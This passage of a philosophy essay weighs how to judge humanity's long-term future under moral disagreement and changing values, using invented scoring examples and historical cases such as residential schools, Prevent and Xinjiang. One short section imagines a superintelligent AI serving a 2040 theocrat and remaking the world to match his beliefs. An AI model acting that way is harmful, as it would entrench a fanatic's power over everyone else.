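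Unanimity, however, leaves most questions open. Here it settles only one of the six possible comparisons, since every view scores lock-in by the creed below A. It does not rank extinction below A, because the suffering view scores extinction higher. This complicates the common assumption that extinction is the easiest catastrophe to agree on. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to agree that humanity should avoid extinction, and to disagree more about everything else.

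The example makes extinction painless, which removes one of the usual reasons for fearing it. *Democratising Risk* cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, rather than because it prevents future people from being born. Greaves lists other grounds for doubting that early extinction would be enormously bad. On some theories of population ethics, it may not be a loss that happy people never exist. Other theories give strong priority to reducing suffering, and some writers believe that humans do so much harm to animals that the world would be better without us. She thinks even people with such doubts are likely to regard a totalitarian takeover backed by advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. These doubts don't show that most people are indifferent to extinction, but a few serious dissenters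 are enough to prevent unanimous agreement that it would be bad, and those dissenters may agree that lock-in would be.

These dissenters also complicate definitions of existential catastrophe. For most of her paper, Greaves assumes that early extinction is terrible and measures other events against it. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. If that fraction is half and the world is on course for A, extinction and the creed's victory both qualify on the welfare and continuity views. On the welfare view, extinction would reduce value by 3 points and the creed's victory by 7. On the continuity view, the reductions would be 14 and 9.

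On the suffering view, however, extinction is a gain of 3, or a loss of −3, so the threshold for an existential catastrophe is half of that, −1.5. An uneventful day has a loss of 0, which is greater than −1.5, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves recognizes that her measure fails for people who don't think extinction is bad, and says they would need a different one.

### Giving each view a weight

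Averaging always produces a winner. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend its best-developed form in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), in which the weights are probabilities. A person who thinks each of the three views has a one-in-three chance of being correct should multiply each score by her confidence in that view and add up the results, as she would with three weather forecasts. This applies expected value to uncertainty about what is good as well as about what will happen.

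The weights could instead represent how many people hold each view. This differs from how likely each view is to be right, since a view held by 60% of the population may have little chance of being right. A method designed for one person who is unsure between three views may not be fair to a society of three groups who are each completely sure of their own. Cremer and Kemp raise this as an open problem for theories of moral uncertainty.

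Small changes in the weights can change the ranking. If the other two views share the remainder equally, B ranks above A once total welfare gets more than about 46% of the weight, and extinction ranks above A once the suffering view gets more than about 74%. Similarly, Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, finds that the value of reducing extinction risk depends partly on how a person divides her confidence between totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and asymmetric views, which count miserable lives against an outcome but don't count happy lives equally in its favor.

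A more serious complaint is that a view can dominate the result because it assigns larger numbers. If B contains trillions of happy people, a total utilitarian might score it at 10,000 instead of 10. A 1% weight on total welfare would then put B far ahead of everything else. *Democratising Risk* notes that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh its rivals under such methods once people assume very large future populations.

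One response is to cap the value that any future can have. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any one time, with freedom, peace and a restored natural world. By ordinary intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. A cap explains that intuition and would stop B's score from growing without limit. But many total utilitarians reject caps, so imposing one overrules part of their view before the weighing starts.

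### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom suggested in 2009, crediting joint work with Ord, that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its probability. The delegates debate, bargain and vote.

If each party has the same number of seats, A wins, beating B and C by two parties to one and D unanimously. The delegates only need to know which futures they prefer, so a party gains nothing by claiming a score of 10,000.

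With 60% of the seats, the welfare party would win every vote. To prevent this, Bostrom proposed that delegates act as if an option's chance of being chosen equaled its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes actually wins. The suffering party's 20% of the seats would then seem to give it a 20% chance of getting extinction, so the other parties would have a reason to offer it concessions.

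This protection doesn't help in a single choice among the four futures. Given the scores in the example, no two parties can find a deal that both prefer, so B wins with 60% of the votes. Minorities have better prospects in a parliament that decides many separate issues, because parties can exchange votes across issues, as in moral trade. So a parliament is more promising for ordinary policy than for an irreversible choice of one future for everybody.

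### Protection against the worst case

The worst-score rule judges each future by the lowest score it gets under any view. Rawls used a similar rule, called maximin, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose principles that protect the worst-off. Applied to moral views, the rule is clearly attractive if the choice is permanent, because it helps avoid disasters. A society that chooses A avoids any outcome that scores −8 or lower under any of the three views.

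The rest of the rule's ranking is less attractive. On the suffering view, B scores −9 and the creed's permanent dictatorship scores −8, so the rule ranks the dictatorship higher, even though B scores better on both of the other views, by 14 points on one of them. If those were the only two options, a rule meant for caution would recommend a permanent dictatorship. A single gloomy view can determine the decision, however little support it has. The economist John Harsanyi had objected to maximin on similar grounds, saying that anyone who followed it could never cross a street, because the worst possible outcome is death.

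Another cautious rule, called minimax regret, is to measure how far each future falls short of each view's favorite and choose the future whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 7 for A, 9 for B, and 14 for both C and D. A still ranks first, but B now ranks above the creed. "Avoid the worst" is therefore too vague for deciding which movements to oppose.

### Whether the scores mean anything across views

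Most of these calculations assume that a point on one view is worth a point on another, which philosophers dispute. Doubling every score in the welfare row doesn't change how the welfare view ranks the futures or the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but it makes B the winner under equal weights, by 3.0 to 2.3. Unless there is a fact about how big a point of welfare is compared with a point of continuity, the average depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The worst-score rule has a related problem, because it requires knowing that −10 for continuity is worse than −9 for suffering. Unanimity and simple majority votes avoid both problems.

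Sometimes two views share a unit of value. Suppose one person thinks only humans matter, and another agrees with her about humans but thinks chickens matter too. Their agreement about humans gives them a common measure for how much is at stake for chickens. The total welfare view and the continuity of communities view have no such overlap, because a language is valuable on the first only if it makes somebody happier, but valuable for its own sake on the second.

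A standard solution is to rescale each view's scores so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. Under equal weights, A then wins by an average of 0.72 to 0.52 for B. But rescaling makes the result depend on which futures are on the list. Suppose the list also included a fifth future, in which an immense happy population depends on a great deal of torture, with scores of 5 for welfare, −100 for suffering and −2 for continuity. No view ranks it first, but including it compresses the suffering view's other scores into a narrower range. That view then has less influence on the choice between A and B, and B wins narrowly, even though every view's original scores for A and B are unchanged.

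Some values may not be comparable at all, even inside one person's head. Someone might be unable to decide between a future that keeps every living language and one with somewhat less chronic pain. If she thought them exactly equal, a tiny improvement to one, such as sparing one more person a headache, should settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, concluded from cases like this that some options are neither better than, worse than nor equal to one another. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides those three. Others say that words like "better" are vague, or that the person doesn't know her own ranking.

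Some outcomes can still be compared under any of these explanations. Few people would hesitate to prevent a century of agony for millions rather than save one dying dialect. Comparisons are hardest when each option has something substantial in its favor.

This suggests a method between unanimity and a single set of weights. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that people can reach firm partial rankings without settling every comparison. Suppose people accept the scores but can agree only that total welfare should get between 20% and 60% of the weight, with the rest shared equally. Every weight in that range puts both A and B above extinction, and extinction above the creed, leaving only the choice between A and B open. So people who disagree widely about how much welfare matters can still agree to oppose both extinction and lock-in, provided that they accept the comparison between scores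 and nobody gives the suffering view nearly all the weight. That is enough for Premise 4 in the clearest cases, but it doesn't settle whether a government should make its citizens more like those who want A or those who want B.

### Whether the intolerant get a vote

The example so far leaves out the people who want D. They have values too, and a rule meant to respect disagreement shouldn't exclude them without a reason. Suppose we add their creed as a fourth view, under which its own permanent rule scores 10 and every other future scores −10.

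Unanimity no longer decides the choice, because the creed's believers prefer D to A. D wins under the worst-score rule, since its lowest score is −8 and every other future gets −10 from somebody. A still has the better equal-weight average, but only by −1.5 to D's −1.75. If the believers hated the alternatives slightly more and scored them −12, D would win on the average too. Rules that give weight to intense or unyielding opposition therefore reward fanaticism.

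In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that a society that tolerates the intolerant without limit will end up with no tolerance at all. He would let them speak as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, but he claimed the right to suppress them if they answered arguments with violence. Rawls similarly argued in *A Theory of Justice* that a just society should restrict an intolerant sect only if it had good reason to believe that the sect threatened its security and free institutions. Both would allow the believers in D to publish and preach, but that is different from giving them military power or giving their ranking equal weight in an irreversible decision.

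Rawls's later idea of an overlapping consensus includes only "reasonable" views, whose holders are willing to live on fair terms with people who disagree. Excluding other views restores the verdict that A is better than D. But a believer in D could fairly complain that this definition of "reasonable" decided the question in advance. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) faces the same complaint, because it proposes that AI systems should meet fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and accommodate different values only within those standards.

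A better defense is to require of the creed only what is required of everyone, which is to leave other people able to object and to try again after losing. This condition doesn't depend on which future a person prefers. A church that thinks outsiders are damned but leaves them alone meets it, and so does a philosopher who argues in print that extinction would be a mercy. Someone who releases a virus to cause extinction fails it, and so does a utilitarian who would forcibly abolish unwilling communities to reach B.

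But the condition isn't neutral either, because it treats the ability to object as more important than getting the best outcome. A convinced total utilitarian could point out that B scores 10 on her view and A only 3, and that losing the ability to object is bad on her view only if it makes people less happy.

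## Judging outcomes when standards change over time

Unlike the people in the invented society with four possible futures, real people change their minds over a century or two. A policy for the long-term future mostly affects people who aren't born yet, and they may judge it by standards that hardly anyone holds today. So even if everyone alive agreed about what makes an outcome good, premise 4 would still be in doubt.

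Someone judging a distant future could use the standards of people alive now or those of the people who will live in it. They could also look for standards that are correct at all times, or ask what people would value if they reflected under ideal conditions.

### A planner in 1700

Suppose a kind, well-read Englishman in 1700 wanted his descendants to flourish and could fix their values for good. The most tolerant book he owned might be by John Locke, who had argued in 1689 that governments should leave people's religion alone. But Locke excluded atheists because he thought promises and oaths had no hold on them. He had also once owned shares in a company that traded in slaves. In 1697, the authorities in Edinburgh had hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy.

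The planner would admire much of modern Britain, where few children die and almost everyone can read. But he would be appalled that women vote and that more than a third of people in England and Wales tell the census they have no religion. Judging by his own standards, he would have tried to prevent both, and he would probably have kept slavery too.

Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* proposes a systematic study of how values might change (axiology is the theory of what is good and bad). He notes that most societies long regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to property-owning men, and that this changed dramatically over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Today's values may also be wrong, so a planner who fixed them now would risk preserving a similar mistake without knowing what it was. The mistake might be in how people treat animals, or in something that nobody yet finds troubling.

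Still, the planner could only start from his own standards, and some of them were good, such as wanting children to live. Some even conflicted with the practices of his day. He already accepted the rule of treating others as you would want them to treat you, and in 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had signed a protest against slavery that appealed to it. His standards would do much less harm if he left his descendants free to correct them.

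### When a policy changes its own judges

A government that changes people's values can't judge the policy by asking them thirty years later whether they are glad of it, because the policy has shaped how they answer. Asking does work for a policy like building a flood barrier, which doesn't change how much residents want to avoid drowning.

In this invented example, a government must choose between policies P and Q, each of which would give the next generation different values. The scores are out of 10.

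| Judges | Score for P's world | Score for Q's world |
|---|---|---|
| People raised under P | 8 | 2 |
| People raised under Q | 2 | 8 |

Whether the government chooses P or Q, a survey thirty years later will find that people strongly prefer the world they have. Anyone who judges by later standards will therefore approve of whichever policy the government chose. In Japan, the reformers of 1947 and the old ministry could each have pointed to contented graduates of their own schools.

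In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew examines the same reasoning in private life, where it takes the form "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". In one example, a woman named Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but waiting three months would remove this risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, so she will be glad she didn't wait. Few people would accept this as a reason to conceive now.

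Pettigrew finds two mistakes in Deborah's reasoning. She ignores what she wants now, and she makes the wrong comparison by asking whether, having had one child, she will prefer that child to the other. He thinks she should compare how good the first outcome would seem to her if she chose it with how good the second would seem if she chose that. For P and Q, both scores are 8, so later approval doesn't favor either policy.

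The two policies may produce different people, not just the same people with different values. Partridge (2001) explains in *Future Generations* that a policy meant to improve the lives of future people also causes different individuals to be born. In that case, nobody raised under P could complain that she would have been better off under Q, because under Q she would never have existed.

### Coming to want what is left

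People may also approve of their world because they have given up on anything better. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to Aesop's fable about a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen gave an example from a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so Sen thought it more likely that they had learned not to complain than that they were healthier.

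Policy Q might get its score of 8 in the same way. Suppose that under Q, girls are kept out of school and raised to think that education is for boys. As women, they may sincerely say that they never wanted to study.

Elster proposed that if people prefer x to y when they face one set of options, but would prefer y to x if they faced another, their circumstances have probably produced their preferences. The generations raised under P and Q show this complete reversal. The reversal is a reason to distrust both generations' approval, but it doesn't show which of them, if either, is mistaken.

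Adapting to circumstances isn't always a failing. People who lose the use of their legs often come to value activities they had ignored, and it would be arrogant to tell them they are deceiving themselves. It is more useful to check whether people still approve of their world after they learn about the alternative. If women raised under Q spend time with women raised under P and still score their own world 8, that is some evidence in Q's favor. The score is weak evidence if the government has to prevent such meetings to keep it high.

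### Giving weight to present and later people

A government could try to take both generations into account. Pettigrew proposes something similar for individuals facing experiences that change their values, such as becoming a parent, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls personally transformative. He treats a person as a collection of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them and must give the future ones some weight. His short summary of the idea, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), adds that whole societies face the same problem when they think about shaping humanity's far future.

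Suppose people alive now score P's world 6 and Q's world 4, and the next generation's score is 8 in both cases. If people alive now give themselves and the next generation equal weight, P gets (6 + 8) / 2 = 7 and Q gets (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. P would win with any weight above zero on the present generation, because the later scores are tied.

When the later scores aren't tied, this method could reward brainwashing. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri scores life as a police officer 2 and life as a conservation officer 6. She expects that if she joins the police, her values will change until she scores police life 18. She should join if she gives her future self a weight of more than a quarter, since (6 − 2) / (18 − 2) = 1/4. If the job raised her score to 42, any weight above a tenth would be enough. By the same arithmetic, a government with powerful enough tools could justify almost any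 world by making people value it highly enough.

Pettigrew's remedy is to give a future self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. He draws on a story from Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973). A young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and signs a document that will give it to the peasants. Because he fears that he will grow more conservative, he makes his wife promise not to cancel the document even if he later asks her to. Years afterward he does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse because the older man is, in an important sense, not the person she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it.

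The remedy makes brainwashing less rewarding, but it favors the present twice, because the present generation's values are used both to judge outcomes and to decide how much weight later people's judgments get. Suppose the present generation gives people raised under P half of the weight, and people raised under Q, whose values differ more from its own, only a quarter. P still gets 7, but Q now gets 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. P's lead has doubled from 1 to 2 only because of that difference in values. The rule would protect a society against good changes in values as well as bad ones. The planner of 1700 could use it to give people today almost no weight.

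Paul doubts that people facing a transformative experience can know the later scores, since nobody knows, for example, what being a parent is like for them until they become one. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover who you would become. That may suit someone considering having a child, but it doesn't help a government choose between P and Q, because the government would discover something new either way.

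### Whether remote generations are too different to plan for

The philosopher Martin Golding took a more radical position in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972). He argued that we have duties to future people only if they belong to our moral community, which depends on whether we would recognize their idea of a good life as good. He thought the case for planning on a generation's behalf grows weaker the more remote it is, because we know less about its ideals.

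Partridge describes Avner de-Shalit's related view that shared culture and moral assumptions can bind generations into a community even if they never meet. For example, American judges still argue about the Constitution of 1787 within a framework that its authors would partly recognize. But de-Shalit accepts that such frameworks change, so it will eventually become doubtful whether remote descendants belong to the same community.

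If people raised under P would share the government's ideals and people raised under Q wouldn't, then on Golding's view the government could escape its duties to posterity by choosing Q. This supports Clayton Hubin's complaint, in a note to *Justice and Future Generations*, that Golding's account leads to an "odd and undesirable form of relativism".

Golding's caution is more useful as advice about what to plan. Whatever people value in 2300, they will probably be better off without radioactive waste in their drinking water. A plan for their religion or family life depends much more on ideals that nobody can predict.

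### Moral progress and value drift

Nobody planned most of the changes in values since 1700. Value drift is change that nobody chose and that isn't necessarily an improvement, while moral progress is change for the better. People today tend to see the last three centuries as progress because values came to resemble their own, but people at the end of any sequence of changes could call it progress for the same reason.

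Suppose a society's values are a position on a line, and each generation moves one step left or right at random. The typical distance from the starting point after n generations is √n steps, which is 2 steps after four generations and 4 steps after sixteen. People who judge the past by their own values will find their grandparents slightly wrong and their remote ancestors very wrong, so history will look like progress toward those values. Danaher observes that differences from present values become more pronounced as we look further back, but either progress or random drift would produce that pattern.

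Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. They count a change in values as progress if it brings people closer to the truth, and as drift if it doesn't. Slavery was already wrong in 1700, and its opponents recognized this before most people did. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that moral truth best explains why so many societies have become more liberal over time. But societies could also move in the same direction because they grow richer and copy one another, even if there were no moral truth. The interview *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* presents the philosopher's view that abolition wasn't inevitable and that moral progress depends heavily on historical accident. If he is right, societies don't reliably find the moral truth, even if it exists.

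Anti-realists deny that such truths exist, so they need another way to tell progress from drift. They could count a change as progress if people would make it after correcting their factual errors and applying their own principles consistently. By that standard, the Germantown protest was a step forward, because many slaveholders accepted the rule it appealed to and broke it every day. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher instead treats morality as something people invented to help them live together, so on his view it progresses when it helps them do so better.

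On the realist account, world P or world Q may really be better, although each generation will feel sure that its own is. On the first anti-realist account, the answer depends on whether either generation has made a mistake. If people raised under Q love their world because they falsely believe it protects them from a wicked minority, moving to Q isn't progress. If neither generation has made a mistake, an anti-realist may have to accept that no further fact settles which world is better.

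In practice, realists and anti-realists can often use the same evidence, since both have reason to distrust a value that depends on a false belief or an inconsistency. Danaher points out that some apparent changes in values are new interpretations of an old one, as when people who had always cared about justice came to think it requires progressive taxation. Others may be responses to new conditions. Either kind of change could look like drift to someone who compares only what people approve of in different centuries.

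### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that modern values are drifting in a dangerous direction. In essays such as *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he compares the evolution of cultures to that of species. Until a few centuries ago, humanity lived in many small cultures, most of them poor. If a culture adopted habits that didn't suit its conditions, famine, disease or a neighboring army might destroy it, and better-adapted cultures would take its place. Today a few enormous cultures share many of their values and are rich enough to survive their mistakes for a long time. Their values also change faster, so harmful changes can accumulate with little to remove them.

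Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. In 2023, South Korea's birth rate was about 0.7 children per woman, while keeping a population steady takes about 2.1. If South Korea's rate held, each generation would be about a third as large as the one before. If low birth rates persist across the modern world, he expects insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, to replace the dominant culture. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also lists high birth rates as a possible advantage of some fanatical ideologies.

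Survival would break the tie between P and Q, but a culture can survive without being good. If women raised under P have 1.4 children each and women raised under Q have 2.1, and these rates persist, P's population would shrink to 13% of its original size after five generations. Yet Q might owe its higher birth rate to keeping girls out of school. Similarly, English culture in 1700 was well adapted in Hanson's sense, and it profited from slavery.

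Hanson usefully points out that a society can lose good values because too few people are left to hold them. But somebody has to judge whether the values that replace them are worse. It is also unclear how much of the fall in birth rates comes from changing values and how much from other causes, such as the cost of housing. A government could reduce housing costs without changing what anyone wants.

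### The long reflection

If neither present nor later opinion is a reliable guide, humanity could take time to think before it does anything irreversible. Ord proposes this in *The Precipice* (2020) and calls it the long reflection. It could take centuries and still be short compared with the future that might follow.

Althaus and his co-authors consider the literal proposal unrealistic, but they think something like it should at least partly guide humanity's biggest decisions. A natural starting point would be to give everyone alive equal representation. A wide range of viewpoints makes it more likely that somebody will find the moral truth, if there is one. If there isn't, people may still agree on principles that hold up from many perspectives.

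A government that took this advice would study P and Q before committing to either. That is sensible if it can wait, but children have to learn something in the meantime, and whatever they learn will affect their values. Values may also drift during the reflection. The people who complete it might approve of its conclusions because the process had shaped their values, which would repeat the problem of P and Q on a larger scale. Hanson objects that only a very powerful world government could stop everyone from taking irreversible actions for so long, and that such a government would itself be dangerous.

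Ideal reflection is hypothetical, so it doesn't require a pause. Its standard is what people would value if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and could vividly imagine other people's lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed a version of it as a goal for a very powerful AI. As *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts it, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more and were "more the people they wished they were".

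The planner of 1700 could accept this standard. He presumably wanted his descendants to have good lives, not just lives he thought were good, so he had reason to want others to change his plan if it was mistaken.

Whether ideal reflection can break the tie between P and Q depends on what the two generations would conclude, and nobody can run the procedure to find out. Suppose that people raised under P would revise their scores to 7 for P's world and 5 for Q's, and people raised under Q would revise theirs to 6 and 4. Both generations would then favor P, and the government could stop relying on its own graduates' approval. But if each generation kept its original scores, the tie would remain.

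### Fanatics who reflect

In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argues that some people would keep terrible values even after reflection. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asks whether people are similar enough at heart to reach the same values after reflecting, and offers Stalin as a reason for doubt. Althaus worries most about fanatics and about malevolent people who endorse their own cruelty.

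Whether it is good to help someone become the person they want to be depends on what kind of person that is. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Giang values seriousness and has no patience for jokes, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Reflection could help him change in a way he already wants. A fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt, so an AI that helped him fulfill that wish could make him worse.

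*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical leader of a theocratic state in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed, and who obtains a superintelligent AI that serves his interests. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. Learning this would be agonizing, and nothing in his past suggests he values the truth enough to want to know it. The AI might conclude that he would rather have the world changed to match his beliefs.

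Whether such a man would keep his values depends on how the designers specify the reflection. If he decides what counts as an improvement, his values will probably change little. If the designers require him to learn the facts and listen to his former prisoners, he may give up many of his beliefs about his enemies. The essay accepts in a note that such a procedure might be possible, and suggests that some fanatics might agree to it if told that more knowledge could only prove them right. But it warns that fanatics are good at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe. A man could also know every fact about his victims and still want them to suffer.

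Yudkowsky once suggested that building an AI that reliably does what its makers intend might take so much humility and moral caution that terrorists who could do it would include the rest of the world in the reflection. Althaus and his co-authors reply that terrorists could steal the technology without acquiring the humility.

Stricter conditions also reflect the values of whoever writes them. In one set of studies that the essay cites, about 19% of participants leaned against the idea that people should revise their beliefs in light of evidence. In a survey in Pakistan, more than 90% of respondents agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Requiring openness to evidence would override what many of these people say they want. This requirement is still easier to defend than most, because it allows people to discover that its designers were wrong. If the planner of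 1700 had instead made belief in God a condition of clear thinking, no amount of reflection could have led his descendants to conclude that an atheist can keep a promise.

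## How attempts to shape values can do harm

The planner of 1700 meant well but would have preserved slavery. Other people have promoted better values and still done damage, because the people they targeted resisted or somebody worse took over their tools. Premise 5 is that an attempt to change values doesn't cause more harm or wrong than it prevents. Past attempts have failed often enough to make that doubtful for many programs, and some of those failures suggest ways to lower the risk.

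### Promoting the wrong values

From 1883, Canada's federal government paid churches to run boarding schools for Indigenous children. The schools separated children from their parents and taught them English or French, Christianity and manual work. Many of the officials and clergy thought this would give the children a better life. About 150,000 children attended before the last schools closed in the 1990s. Staff punished many of them for speaking their own languages, and some beat or sexually abused them. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (2015) identified 3,200 deaths and called the policy cultural genocide.

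In 1907 Peter Bryce, the government's own medical inspector, reported that almost a quarter of 1,537 pupils from 15 schools had died. The government kept the schools open, and in 1920 it gave itself broader powers to compel attendance. Most of the parents couldn't vote in federal elections until 1960. Officials also had a ready excuse for ignoring the parents' objections, which they expected because they thought the parents' values were the problem.

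Other programs to change values can go wrong in the same way, because the people best placed to notice a mistake are often those whose judgment the organizers distrust. An obvious protection is to let those people object and to keep the change reversible.

### What a way back is worth

The following example is invented. A government promotes new values. With probability p they are better than the old ones, which brings a gain G. Otherwise they are worse, which brings a loss L. If the change is permanent, its expected value is

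pG − (1 − p)L.

Suppose instead that later generations can revise the change, and that they keep 80% of good changes and correct 80% of bad ones. The expected value is then

0.8pG − 0.2(1 − p)L.

| Chance that the new values are better | Gain if better | Loss if worse | Permanent change | Revisable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| 90% | 100 | 300 | 60 | 66 |

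When the gain and the loss are equal, the revisable change is better if p is below 80%. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a success does good, that threshold rises to about 92%.

Someone who is 95% sure of their values would therefore make them permanent if the stakes were equal. But people who feel that sure are often wrong, and fanatics feel the most sure. Suppose that planners who claim 95% confidence are right only 75% of the time. Making their values permanent scores 90 by their own estimate, against 75 for not doing so, but at the true rate it scores 50 against 55.

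The example also assumes that later generations can tell good changes from bad ones. If they undo half of each, a revisable change is worth half as much as a permanent one. A hostile movement could also overturn good values while bad ones are corrected at the usual rate. If only half of the good changes survived, then at 70% a permanent change would be worth 40 and a revisable one 29. This is the best argument for locking in good values, though a hostile movement could use the same argument to lock in its own.

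### When the targets resist

Some campaigns strengthen the values they attack. In 1919 Indiana and Ohio banned German from their elementary schools, hoping to make German-American children more American. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) compared people who were at school during the bans with older people, and with German-Americans across the border in Michigan and Kentucky. Children of German immigrants who lived under the bans were later 6–9 percentage points more likely to marry other German-Americans, and 7–9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children names that were more distinctively German, by about the difference between Ted and Adelbert.

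Fouka attributes the backlash to parents making up at home for what the schools had stopped teaching. It was stronger in counties with fewer Germans, where parents couldn't rely on neighbors to pass on the culture, and in counties with more Lutherans, whose church valued schooling in German. Among people with only one German parent, the backlash was weaker or reversed.

An average can hide such a split. A study of English-only school laws in general, as summarized by SIOE, a society for research on institutions, found that they made very little difference to immigrant children on average. Fouka likewise found no clear effect on assimilation across all German-Americans, but the gap between committed and mixed families grew. The most committed families reacted worst, which is a bad result for anyone who hopes to reduce fanaticism. Ćirković raises a more extreme version of this worry when he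 claims that repression turns some people into would-be destroyers.

Democracies that try to prevent terrorism face this problem too. Britain's Prevent program, which began in 2003, tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Schools, hospitals and other public bodies have a legal duty to take part, and can refer people they are worried about to the police. Suitable cases go to a local panel, which can offer a mentor to discuss ideology or theology, and help with schooling, housing or mental health. In 2017 a United Nations expert said that Prevent was having the opposite of its intended effect by stigmatizing and alienating parts of the population.

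In *Lessons for Prevent*, the program's interim independent commissioner agrees that coercion breeds resentment but doubts that most British Muslims feel it (Anderson 2025). In a survey published in 2020, 56% of British Muslims had never heard of Prevent. After reading a neutral description, 80% gave it full or qualified support, compared with 85% of the wider public. The survey is good evidence against a mass backlash but less informative about the small number of angry young men whose reaction matters most.

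Even a rare reaction could outweigh the benefits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials screen 10,000 people, ten of whom would otherwise become killers. If they judge each person correctly 90% of the time, they flag nine of the ten and 999 harmless people. If the experience made only 1% of those 999 dangerous, the program would create about ten new killers. Nobody has measured the real percentage. The benefits are also uncertain. The National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* reports signs that Prevent helps many of the people it supports, but says it is inherently difficult to prove that the program reduces terrorism.

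Prevent guards against resentment mainly by requiring consent for most of its support. Most practitioners told Anderson that the program couldn't work without consent. But a committed person can easily evade a voluntary program. Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him in 2014, hid his beliefs at his only meeting with a mentor. The police had commissioned further meetings, but they never took place. In 2021 he murdered the member of parliament David Amess.

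### How "extremist" comes to cover more people

A teacher who fails to report a future killer may face a public inquiry, but hardly anyone will blame her for reporting a harmless boy. People therefore tend to apply labels such as "extremist" more widely over time, even when nobody intends persecution. The UK's Prevent programme at first covered only Islamist terrorism. In 2011 the government extended it to all forms of terrorism and to non-violent extremism. Since April 2024 it has used 16 categories, including environmental extremism, a fascination with extreme violence, and "No Ideology Identified".

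Referrals reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, according to the National Audit Office, which thinks publicity about an attack in Southport may have contributed. Police judged 78% ineligible for the panels' support, usually because they saw no risk of radicalisation. Only 30% of referrals involved a clear, dominant extremist ideology, down from 73% in 2017. Here the label has spread mainly to troubled teenagers rather than dissenters.

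British terrorism law comes closer to covering dissent. The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice* (2025) warns that the law's broad definition of terrorism risks treating legitimate protest as terrorism. The government's separate 2024 definition of extremism begins with promoting "an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance", and a hostile official could find intolerance in many religions and political parties. That definition has no force in criminal law, which limits how such an official could use it.

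China's campaign in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live, shows how broadly a government can apply such a label when courts and newspapers can't resist. In 2017 the regional government listed signs of extremism that included full-face veils, "abnormal" beards and refusing to watch state television. The authorities then confined Uyghurs and other Muslims, around a million or more by many outside estimates, in re-education centers. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) investigated the campaign and concluded that serious violations had occurred and that allegations of torture, including forced medical treatment, were credible, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it 'reasonable to conclude' forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022). China rejects these findings and says the centers taught job skills.

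A man can have a long beard without having any of the three marks of fanaticism. A definition based on violent acts is harder to apply too broadly than one based on beliefs or their outward signs. The Bingham Centre's commission would define terrorism as acts intended to coerce, compel or subvert a government or an international governmental organization. Property damage would count only if it seriously endangered life, national security or public safety, or involved arson, explosives or firearms.

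Narrow labels can also do harm. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, had no clear ideology. His school had referred him to Prevent three times, and police rejected the referral each time. Anderson concludes that the program should cover people like him. The commission would reserve counter-terrorism resources for terrorism and support separate responses to other violence. The two approaches could be combined if a school could get help for a violent boy without anyone first having to decide whether he was an extremist.

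### When the wrong people inherit the tools

Fanatics can also take over a program meant to counter them. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, political news on the radio favored the government over the Nazis. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) used differences in signal strength to estimate the effect and found that radio reduced the Nazi vote between 1929 and 1932. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and his party took control of broadcasting. At the election five weeks later, radio increased the Nazi vote. Later broadcasts encouraged people to denounce Jews.

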